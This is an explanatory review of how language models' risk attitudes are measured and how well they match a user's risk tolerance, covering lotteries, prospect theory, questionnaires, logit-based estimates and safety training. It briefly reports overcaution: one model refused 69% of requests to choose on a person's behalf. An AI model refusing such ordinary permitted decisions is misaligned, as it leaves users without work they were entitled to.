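# Risk preferences of language models and how well they follow a user's risk tolerance

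## Risk attitudes and how they are measured

A risk attitude is a tendency to accept or avoid uncertain outcomes when choosing among options. Economists have long measured people's risk attitudes, mostly with small gambles and questionnaires, and researchers now use the same methods on language models. They do so because language models advise people about money and, as agents, carry out decisions with little supervision. Many of those decisions involve a choice between a higher average result and a more predictable one.

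Suppose a user tells an agent to invest her savings "moderately". *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reproduces a "moderate" model portfolio from the brokerage Charles Schwab, with 60% stocks, 30% bonds and 10% cash. From 1970 to 2014, that mix would have returned 9.4% a year, with a maximum loss of 32.3%. Schwab's conservative portfolio, with 30% in stocks, would have returned 8.1% with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and its aggressive one, with 80% in stocks, would have returned 10.0% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. If the user takes "moderately" to mean never losing more than a tenth of her money, even the conservative portfolio is too risky for her. Her instruction rules out the extremes but doesn't specify how much risk she would accept for a given gain in return.

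Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a model acts, cannot specify their preferences in advance for every decision the model will face. When the principal's instructions don't cover a decision involving risk, the model relies on its default risk attitude, the tendency it shows without instructions.

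### Lotteries, utility and certainty equivalents

In this literature, a lottery is any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. Its expected value is the average payoff, calculated by multiplying each amount by its probability and adding the products. An even chance of $50 or $150 has an expected value of $100. Expected value does not reflect the spread of the payoffs, which matters to most people. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Hardly anyone would treat these as the same bet, although both have an expected value of 4.5.

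A chooser who cares only about expected value is risk neutral. A risk-averse chooser prefers a sure $100 to a lottery with equal chances of $50 and $150, and a risk-seeking chooser prefers the lottery. The certainty equivalent measures this preference as the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the lottery. If the least someone would accept in place of this lottery is $80, her certainty equivalent is $80, and her risk premium is the $20 difference between that and the lottery's expected value.

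Economists usually model such choices through utility, a measure of how much a chooser values an outcome. In expected utility theory she averages utilities where a risk-neutral person would average dollars:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here each x is a payoff, p its probability and u(x) its utility. If every extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before, then falling from $100 to $50 costs more utility than rising from $100 to $150 adds, and the chooser is risk averse. One standard utility function has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

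u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or u(x) = ln x when r = 1

The number r is the CRRA coefficient. An agent is risk neutral when r is zero, risk averse when it is positive and risk seeking when it is negative. At r = 1, utility is ln x, so the lottery over $50 and $150 has an expected utility of (ln 50 + ln 150)/2 = ln 86.60 and a certainty equivalent of $86.60. At r = 2, utility is −1/x, so the expected utility is the average of −1/50 and −1/150, which is −1/75, and the certainty equivalent is $75.

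| CRRA coefficient | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of $50 or $150 | Risk premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.5 | $93.30 | $6.70 |
| 1 | $86.60 | $13.40 |
| 2 | $75.00 | $25.00 |
| 3 | $67.08 | $32.92 |

Researchers can also measure a certainty equivalent directly, without assuming a utility function. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) give a model a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing. They vary the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens and present each of the eleven choices 50 times. The model's certainty equivalent is the sure payment at which it is indifferent between the two options, which is 10 tokens for a risk-neutral chooser.

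### Prospect theory

People violate expected utility theory in predictable ways. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, most choose the $5 million gamble. No utility function is consistent with both choices, because the second problem is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, which doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility.

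The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe what people do in such cases. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and do not weigh probabilities in proportion to their size. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the following version.

Value of a gain of x: v(x) = x^σ

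Loss aversion: v(−x) = −λ · x^σ

Probability weighting: w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When σ is below 1, value grows more slowly as amounts rise. When λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Wang, Lin and colleagues use σ = 0.670, λ = 2.630 and γ = 0.685 as their human benchmark. A person with those values treats a 5% chance roughly like an 11% chance and a 95% chance like an 85% chance. She would accept a coin flip that could lose her $100 only if she could win about $420 or more.

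The reference point also explains framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, recounted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, 72% of people chose a programme certain to save 200 of 600 patients over a gamble on saving all of them. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

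Researchers can fit σ, λ and γ to any set of choices, even choices that prospect theory does not describe. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore checked the fit for seven models. For two of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it was too poor for the parameters to mean much. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met their criteria, but its λ of 0.010 would make it almost indifferent to losses, and they interpreted this value as a sign of irregular choice rather than a stable attitude. Expected utility functions can also fit poorly. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many utility functions to six models' choices between pairs of lotteries. The best function correctly predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices on new questions, but only 60% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's, where random guessing would get about 50%. A CRRA coefficient for a model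 as hard to predict as the latter would describe little more than noise.

### The instruments

Much of the evidence on language models comes from four instruments that researchers built to measure risk attitudes in people, and a model's score on one cannot be converted precisely into a score on another.

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) had people make ten choices between a safer Option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier Option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Under both options, the chance of the higher amount is 10% in row 1 and rises by 10 percentage points per row, reaching 100% in row 10. Option A's expected payoff is $1.17 higher in row 1 and $0.16 higher in row 4, but Option B's is higher from row 5 on. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A in rows 1 to 4 and then switches to B, while a risk-averse person stays with A for longer. Row 10 also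 serves as a comprehension check, because the choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85.

Each number of safe choices corresponds to a range of CRRA coefficients. The table also gives the share of people who made that many safe choices at the original stakes, which were paid in cash, and at stakes twenty times higher, which were first hypothetical and then real.

| Safe choices | CRRA coefficient | Low stakes, real | 20× stakes, hypothetical | 20× stakes, real |
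| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

About two thirds of people were risk averse even with a few dollars at stake. Raising the stakes made people much more cautious when the money was real, but made little difference when it was hypothetical. The effect of real stakes is hard to reconcile with CRRA, under which multiplying every payoff by the same factor should leave choices unchanged. A language model usually isn't paid for its answers, so as a subject it most resembles the people in the hypothetical condition.

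The standard list also cannot show whether a model has hit a target at high levels of risk aversion, because a chooser with a coefficient of 2 and one with a coefficient of 5 both make nine safe choices. There is some doubt about what the count measures. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) calls the task the "gold standard" of the field but reports no correlation between the number of safe choices people make and choices that reveal a concave utility function, the downward-bending kind that is supposed to produce risk aversion. The ranges in the table hold only for someone whose utility has the CRRA form.

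The investment question is simpler: the chooser decides how much of a sum of money to put into a risky asset. In the usual version, according to IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences*, the asset pays 2.5 times the stake with probability 50% and nothing otherwise. Each dollar invested returns $1.25 on average, so risk-neutral and risk-seeking choosers both invest everything, and their answers don't distinguish them. With $10 to invest and no other wealth taken into account, a CRRA coefficient of 1 implies a stake of $1.67 and a coefficient of 2 a stake of $0.82.

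Small changes in the terms of an investment task affect what the answers show about risk aversion. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave models $10 and an asset that "either doubles the investment or loses it all with a 50% chance". The asset's expected gain is zero, so any risk-averse chooser should keep the whole $10, a risk seeker should invest it all, and a risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer any amount. Investing $4 implies a risk-aversion coefficient of about 0.4 under the usual terms, but no particular degree of aversion under these. Ouyang and colleagues can still use the amounts to rank models from cautious to bold.

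Financial firms mostly rely on questionnaires. The Grable and Lytton risk tolerance scale has 13 multiple-choice items. Each answer has a hidden score, and the total places the respondent in one of five levels from low to high. In one item, which Wang, Li and Chen reproduce, a game-show contestant may take $1,000 in cash (1 point), a 50% chance of $5,000 (2 points), a 25% chance of $10,000 (3 points) or a 5% chance of $100,000 (4 points). The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so a risk-neutral contestant would pick the 5% chance of $100,000 and get the highest score. A model that scores "average" on this scale is therefore not necessarily risk neutral in the economist's sense.

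The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) covers more areas of life. Respondents rate how likely they would be to take financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. Wang, Li and Chen use it to test whether a risk preference they trained into a model with lotteries carries over to other settings.

People's results on different measures of risk attitude agree poorly. IZA World of Labor describes the correlations as quite low, and Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a review in which even the ranking of people from most to least cautious depends on the method. The measures may still reflect a common trait. In a German survey that Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite, a single factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in how willing people said they were to take risks in different areas of life. Because people's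 results also differ between tests, inconsistent results from a language model are weak evidence of a kind of incoherence specific to machines.

### Attitude, perception and the value of money

A person may turn down an investment because she thinks a crash is likely, or because she dislikes the risk even though she agrees with others about its size. Risk perception is her belief about how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and risk attitude is how she chooses given that belief. DOSPERT distinguishes the two by asking respondents how likely they are to do each activity and, separately, how risky it seems.

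Lotteries with stated probabilities leave little room for differences in how likely an outcome seems, but in everyday requests to an agent, people describe risks in words that the model may interpret differently. Wang, Lin and colleagues estimate how models read such words by offering the same prize at a numerical probability and at a verbal one, and looking for the point at which the model is indifferent between them. For comparison, they use human readings of 80% for "likely", 60% for "possible" and 20% for "doubtful". If a model reads a "likely" gain as 60% when its user means 80%, it will look more cautious than the user even if both have the same attitude to risk.

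Mikaelson and colleagues also note that someone may prefer a small sure sum to a slim chance of a fortune either because she wants certainty or because she has no use for a fortune. The CRRA coefficient combines both reasons into one number. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep them separate, and describe a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that does so by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100 has an expected value of 50. The chooser is sure of at least −100 and has a 0.5 chance of 300 more. If she squares that 0.5, she values the bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 and declines it, even though every dollar is worth the same to her. The two explanations can predict the same choice for a single investment, but the difference matters when an agent makes other kinds of decisions, because a user's dwindling need for extra dollars doesn't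 indicate how tight a flight connection she would accept.

### How a language model makes a choice

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text that it receives is the prompt. From the prompt the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

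Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the safe option is A, the risky option is B, and the model's logit for "A" is higher by 1. Ignoring other tokens, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature therefore changes the share of safe answers without changing how the model ranks the options. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem in open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, by reading the logits directly and treating them as utilities. For proprietary models, they have to ask the same question many times and estimate the preference from the answers. Their experiments limit the model to one token, so it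 can't write out any reasoning before it chooses. A reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, may calculate the expected values first, and that alone can make its choices different.

Training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of requests and good responses. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer. Both stages are forms of fine-tuning, which is further training that, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its logits.

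### Why the match with the user matters

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think about an agent that takes risks for someone else. It can be seen as a proxy, which should take the risks its user would take. It can also be seen as an off-the-shelf tool with a risk attitude that the developer has chosen and disclosed, much as a retirement plan offers a short menu of funds.

The case for proxies is that people may care about risk for its own sake. A cautious client's adviser might stake her retirement savings on a wild bet, win, and leave her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. She has lost no money, but if she minds having her savings put at risk, he has still done something she objects to. But copying the user can also serve her badly. Someone who picks the safe investment every time will very probably retire with less, and some users want risks that no responsible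 developer would help them take. Risk attitudes are also hard to measure, since the instruments agree so little. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean toward tools for these reasons. They suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and matching them to one of a few ready-made agents, which could then adjust to the user within a particular domain.

Offering a menu still requires control over a model's risk attitude, because a tool has to match its label, just as a proxy has to match its user. Telling an agent to "be risk averse" may not achieve either match. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect such instructions to fail where users do not know their own attitudes or cannot describe them, and they warn that models tend to apply an instruction too broadly. Measuring a user's risk attitude also does not establish her risk capacity, which is how much loss she can afford.

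### Direction, level, transfer and persistence

Whether a model adopts a stated risk tolerance involves four separate questions. For example, a user with a CRRA coefficient of 2 values an equal chance of $50 or $150 at $75, while an agent might value it at $95 by default.

Direction is whether a request for caution lowers the agent's figure at all. Level is whether the figure reaches $75. An agent that stops at $86.60 has moved in the right direction but is still acting for someone with half her risk aversion. Transfer is whether the agent shows the same attitude in tasks other than the one used to adjust or test it, such as dividing her savings between stocks and bonds or choosing an insurance policy. Persistence is whether it keeps that attitude through a long run of decisions, after gains and losses and with the original instruction far back in the prompt. Over such a run, the total risk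 also matters, because fifty trades that she would have approved individually can add up to a loss that she would never have agreed to risk.

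## Risk aversion when no attitude is specified

An agent's default attitude to risk affects whether it needs an instruction about risk and how strong that instruction has to be. Some researchers have concluded that language models are risk averse by default. The most detailed evidence comes from Buchanan and Foster, who published estimates for twelve models in July 2026. Other tests, especially those of newer models, have produced more mixed results.

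### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked each model to pick one of two options for "your annual financial portfolio". The prompt gave each option's expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary around their average, but didn't indicate how much risk to take. It ended with "I choose Option", and the model had to continue with a single token, A or B.

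Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. In the pairs that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate risk attitudes, the option with the higher expected return also had the higher standard deviation, so the model had to trade return against risk. A risk-neutral chooser would always pick the option with the higher expected return.

Seven of the models were open-weight: Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and 14B. The other five were proprietary: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

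### Why logits can be read as utilities

The softmax formula has the same form as a model of human choice that the economist Daniel McFadden described in 1972. In a random utility model, the utility of option i has a fixed part and a random part:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

The chooser takes the option with the highest total. Suppose the ε terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Option i wins if, for every other option j, εⱼ is below (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + εᵢ. For a given εᵢ, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities. Averaging over all possible values of εᵢ, with the substitution t = e^(−εᵢ), leaves a simple integral:

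P(i) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula. The logits take the place of the fixed utilities, which economists have to infer from people's choices, and the temperature sets the size of the random part.

This equivalence follows from softmax, so it would hold even for an untrained network with meaningless logits. The logits reflect a preference about risk only if they also respond to return and risk in much the same way across pairs of portfolios. Buchanan and Foster found reasonable consistency of this kind. All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, and their rankings rarely formed cycles. However, the order of the options and the presence of an inferior third option affected how strongly the models preferred one portfolio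 to another.

### Estimating risk aversion

To get from logits to a measure of risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, has the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The term in brackets, R, is the average squared return. If β is zero, only the expected return matters. A positive β means risk aversion, and a negative β means risk seeking.

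They then assume that each option's logit equals κV plus a constant that both options in the prompt share. Subtracting one logit from the other removes the constant:

u(A) − u(B) = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

Here Δμ and ΔR are the differences in μ and R between the two portfolios. A regression of the logit gap on Δμ and ΔR has slopes κ and −κβ, so their ratio gives β. Buchanan and Foster ran this regression on 680 pairs of portfolios. They showed every pair in both orders so that any constant advantage of the first position would cancel out.

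For the proprietary models they worked from answers alone. They put 400 pairs to each model in both orders, asking 20 times per order, and fitted the probability of answering A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(κ/τ)(Δμ − βΔR)))

They chose the parameters that make the observed answers most likely. β again comes from a ratio of slopes. A higher temperature τ shrinks both slopes by the same factor, so it doesn't bias β.

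| Model | β (risk aversion) | κ (strength of response) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.162 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 |
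| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.311 |

All twelve estimates are positive, and the highest is almost four times the lowest. A choice between two portfolios shows what such differences mean in practice. The first has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, so its R is 100 + 64 = 164. The second has an expected return of 14% and a standard deviation of 35%, so its R is 1,225 + 196 = 1,421. The second portfolio's expected return is 6 points higher and its R is 1,257 higher, so a chooser is indifferent between them when β is 6/1,257, or about 0.0048.

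GPT-4o, at 0.007, values the first portfolio at 6.9 and the second at 4.1, so it prefers the first. Ministral 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 also prefer the first. Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 0.004, values them at 7.3 and 8.3, so it prefers the second. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B are close to indifferent, and the remaining five models prefer the second. Two users who make the same request in different products could therefore end up with very different amounts of risk.

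At a temperature of 1, a model doesn't always act on these preferences. The fitted values imply that GPT-4o would take the safer portfolio about 75% of the time, and that Haiku would take the riskier one about 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B has a higher β than GPT-4o, but its κ is so low that it would take the safer portfolio only about 55% of the time.

β can also be put on a more familiar scale. If the portfolio is all the wealth the chooser has, relative risk aversion for small risks around a zero return is 200β. That gives about 0.6 for Qwen 3 8B, 1.4 for GPT-4o and 2.3 for Ministral 3. The conversion is rough, because the assumed function isn't CRRA and behaves oddly at high returns. With Ministral 3's β, it peaks at a return of 44%, after which every further gain lowers utility. Few investors would agree with that, and a portfolio with a standard deviation of 55% would often return more.

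The highest estimates of β are less reliable than the lowest. When Buchanan and Foster reworded the prompt, Ministral 3's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004. When they presented the options as a compact list, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which is practically risk neutral. Most of the open-weight models were risk averse in this task under all three wordings, but the ranking of the models changed.

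### Comparisons with people

Buchanan and Foster compare models with a risk-neutral chooser. Most people aren't risk neutral either, so a model could be risk averse in this sense and still take more risk than its user would like.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, with people who had answered lottery questions in transport surveys. The surveys covered 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 taxi drivers in Dhaka and 145 people in Nanjing. For each respondent, Song and colleagues told the model to play someone of the same age, gender, education, income and city, asked it the same lottery questions three times each, and kept the majority answer to each question. They then estimated CRRA coefficients for the people and their simulated counterparts.

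| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o was more risk averse than people in every city. The gap is large in Sydney, where an even chance of $50 or $150 is worth about $94 under the human coefficient and about $82 under GPT-4o's. o1-mini was more risk averse than people in only three of the cities, although Song and colleagues describe both models as more risk averse than people. In Hong Kong, where most of the respondents came from, o1-mini was less risk averse than people.

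The language of the prompt also mattered. With Chinese instead of English prompts, GPT-4o's coefficient for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951, much further from the human figure, even though most people there speak Chinese.

There are three reasons not to treat these figures as pure defaults. First, the models were predicting the choices of particular people, so the results may reflect a mistaken idea of how cautious people are. Second, the prompt told the models to weigh expected income against potential risks. Third, careless answers to these questions look cautious. The gamble had the higher expected value in eight of the nine Sydney questions, so a risk-neutral person would take the safe option once, while someone answering at random would take it four or five times. Taking the majority of three answers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

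A questionnaire gives a different impression of GPT-4o. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, 100 times each. The prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor" and did not specify the investor's attitude to risk. Five of the seven questions produce a risk tolerance score, and the other two are about the investor's time horizon.

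GPT-4o scored 24.68 on average, Gemini 20.00 and Llama 19.68. Under Schwab's categories, GPT-4o is a "moderately aggressive" investor and the other two are moderate. Gemini's profile was the same in all 100 runs, while GPT-4o's varied most. All three usually answered as long-term investors, and only one of the 300 sets of answers gave a horizon under three years.

GPT-4o is much more cautious than people in Song and colleagues' lotteries, but it leans toward risk-taking on a questionnaire that a brokerage uses with its clients. It is also more risk averse than Llama 3.1 70B in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices but less risk averse on the questionnaire. This may be partly because two of the questionnaire's five risk questions are about investment knowledge and assets the investor has owned. A language model has never owned any assets, so it has to invent an investor, and a knowledgeable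 investor who has owned stocks will get a high score.

De Silva, Choukhmane and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated people who follow a language model's recommendations throughout their lives. On average, the model recommended holding about 65% of financial wealth in stocks, with the share declining from around age 45. A risk-neutral investor who expects stocks to return more than bonds would hold only stocks, so by that standard the advice is risk averse. But 65% is close to what retirement savers choose during their working lives when they actively pick a portfolio.

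### Risk aversion or loss aversion

The conclusion also depends on the utility function that researchers fit. If returns follow a normal distribution, the riskier portfolio in the example above loses money about one year in three and the safer one about one year in five. A model might avoid the riskier one because it penalizes all variability or because it gives extra weight to losses. Buchanan and Foster's formula has no separate term for losses, so β reflects both.

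*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) measured risk aversion and loss aversion separately in Qwen2.5-32B. The study offered the model choices between gambles and sure amounts in 56 configurations, 100 times each, and fitted prospect theory to the answers. For gambles with only gains, the exponent of the value function was 1.062 and the probability weighting was almost exactly linear, which makes the model very nearly risk neutral. When losses were possible, the model showed loss aversion, with a λ of 1.54, compared with about 2.25 in the classic human estimate. A test that included possible losses might therefore have classified the model as risk averse, even though it was nearly neutral over gains alone.

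Even that loss aversion disappeared when Corazzini and colleagues told the model to play as "Joseph" or "Kelly". For both names, λ fell to 0.80, which would mean that losses weigh less than gains. The formula also fitted choices involving losses less well than choices involving only gains. Newer models show little loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a λ between 1.07 and 1.28 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at most 1.04 for GPT-5 nano.

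### Newer models

Most of the models above date from 2024 and 2025. Tests from late 2026 suggest that many of their successors are close to risk neutral in simple lotteries. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, five models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) took a gamble on 94% to nearly 100% of trials when its expected value was higher than the sure option's, and on at most 10% when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 84% of the favourable gambles. When the expected values were equal, most models took the sure option, so some caution remained, but it affected choices only when it did not reduce expected value.

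By contrast, GPT-4o mini took 54% of the gambles with a lower expected value, which suggests that it is either risk-seeking or answering almost at random. Buchanan and Foster nevertheless classify it as one of their twelve risk-averse models.

Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar trend across generations with their gamble on 20 tokens or nothing. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure amounts to risk neutrality because the sure payments rise in whole tokens, so a model that gambles when offered 9 and takes the sure payment when offered 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5.

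That result describes choices a model makes for itself, but an agent usually chooses for someone else. Mikaelson and colleagues also asked nine models to decide on a person's behalf by estimating what that person would prefer.

| Model | Certainty equivalent, for itself | For a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
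| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

Five models were clearly more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves: Kimi K3, Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The other four made almost no distinction. People tend to be risk averse, so the first group's adjustment is in the right direction, but it is modest. Even Kimi K3's figure of 7.76 corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of only about 0.27, below Song and colleagues' estimates for people in three of their four cities, though the comparison is approximate because the lotteries differ. Mikaelson and colleagues could not produce a usable estimate for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which refused 69% of the requests to choose for a person.

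Models can be nearly risk neutral with a few tokens and still be risk averse with large sums. In another test, Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles with an even chance of paying 50% more or 50% less than their average, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. These gambles have the same proportions as the $50 or $150 lottery, so giving up 8%, 15% or 24% corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of about 0.6, 1.1 or 1.9. People also became more cautious when Holt and Laury raised real stakes.

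Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake. Qwen3-8B was also the least risk-averse model in Buchanan and Foster's sample. Its β there would imply a discount of about 7% on these gambles if the model treated the payoff as its whole wealth, so the two results disagree by less than the labels "risk averse" and "risk neutral" suggest.

### Reasoning before the choice

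Buchanan and Foster measure a model's risk attitude before it has written anything. Letting the model reason first often brings its choices closer to risk neutrality. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds near-neutral choices among reasoning models, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that small open models such as Qwen3 follow expected value much more closely with their thinking mode on. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token lottery, older GPT models were also closer to neutral when asked to explain their thinking than when asked only for an answer.

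Portfolio choices don't show the same effect. Buchanan and Foster repeated their experiment with four models that explained their reasoning before choosing. β fell from 0.009 to 0.005 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.011 to 0.006 for Ministral 3, but rose from 0.008 to 0.010 for Gemma 2 and from 0.003 to 0.004 for Qwen 3 8B. All four remained risk averse. One likely reason is that a model must calculate a lottery's expected value before it can reliably act on it, whereas the portfolio prompt states the expected return, so the model can use its reasoning to consider how much the risk should count.

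Models' ability to calculate expected value doesn't fully explain their choices in lotteries and everyday scenarios either. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind more than 13,000 choices that went against expected value. Most models had calculated the expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and they rarely got it wrong. Older models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 let details of the situation override it more often than their successors, which more often acted on the number alone. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice.

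Investment is the main exception among the newer models. Mikaelson and colleagues asked them to act as a fund manager choosing, for a teachers' pension fund, between a sure annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to neutral in nearly every other scenario, preferred sure returns even when these were more than a fifth below the gamble's 7% average. Claude Opus 5 also chose the sure return, arguing that a pension fund has fixed obligations and that retirees can do little to recover from a shortfall. These are good reasons for caution, and a human manager might give them too. An agent that looks risk neutral in a lottery test may therefore be much more cautious with a client's retirement savings, even if the client has said nothing about risk.

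## Whether safety training makes models more cautious

Some of the caution in language models may come from safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to give honest, helpful answers. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) make the most detailed case for this in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They argue that models have stable risk preferences, that these differ widely between models, and that models with better safety rankings tend to be more cautious. To test for causation, they tuned five models to be more harmless, helpful and honest, and the tuned versions took less risk. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its risk appetite by 2 to 8%. They also claim that instructions to take risks do not remove this caution, and that the caution affects economic forecasts. Their results support some of these claims much better than others.

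### Differences between models

In July 2024, Ouyang and colleagues had tested 30 models and tuned one. The December 2025 version covers 50, from tiny open models to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all available by January 2025. Each model answered five questions 100 times:

- whether it is risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse
- how willing it is to take risks, from 0 to 10
- how much of $10 it would bet on a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet, with a 67% chance of losing it
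- which of six gambles it prefers, from a sure 28 (option A) to an even chance of 2 or 70 (option F)
- how much it would put into a stock index fund instead of Treasury bonds, from 0 to 10

The models' average bets ranged from $0 for two Gemma 2 models to $9.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their ranking on the stock question stayed similar when the stakes were 100 times higher. But the "risk persona" that Ouyang and colleagues attribute to each model is less stable across questions. Zephyr-7B-beta called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers, yet its score for willingness to take risks, 8.11, was the highest of any model.

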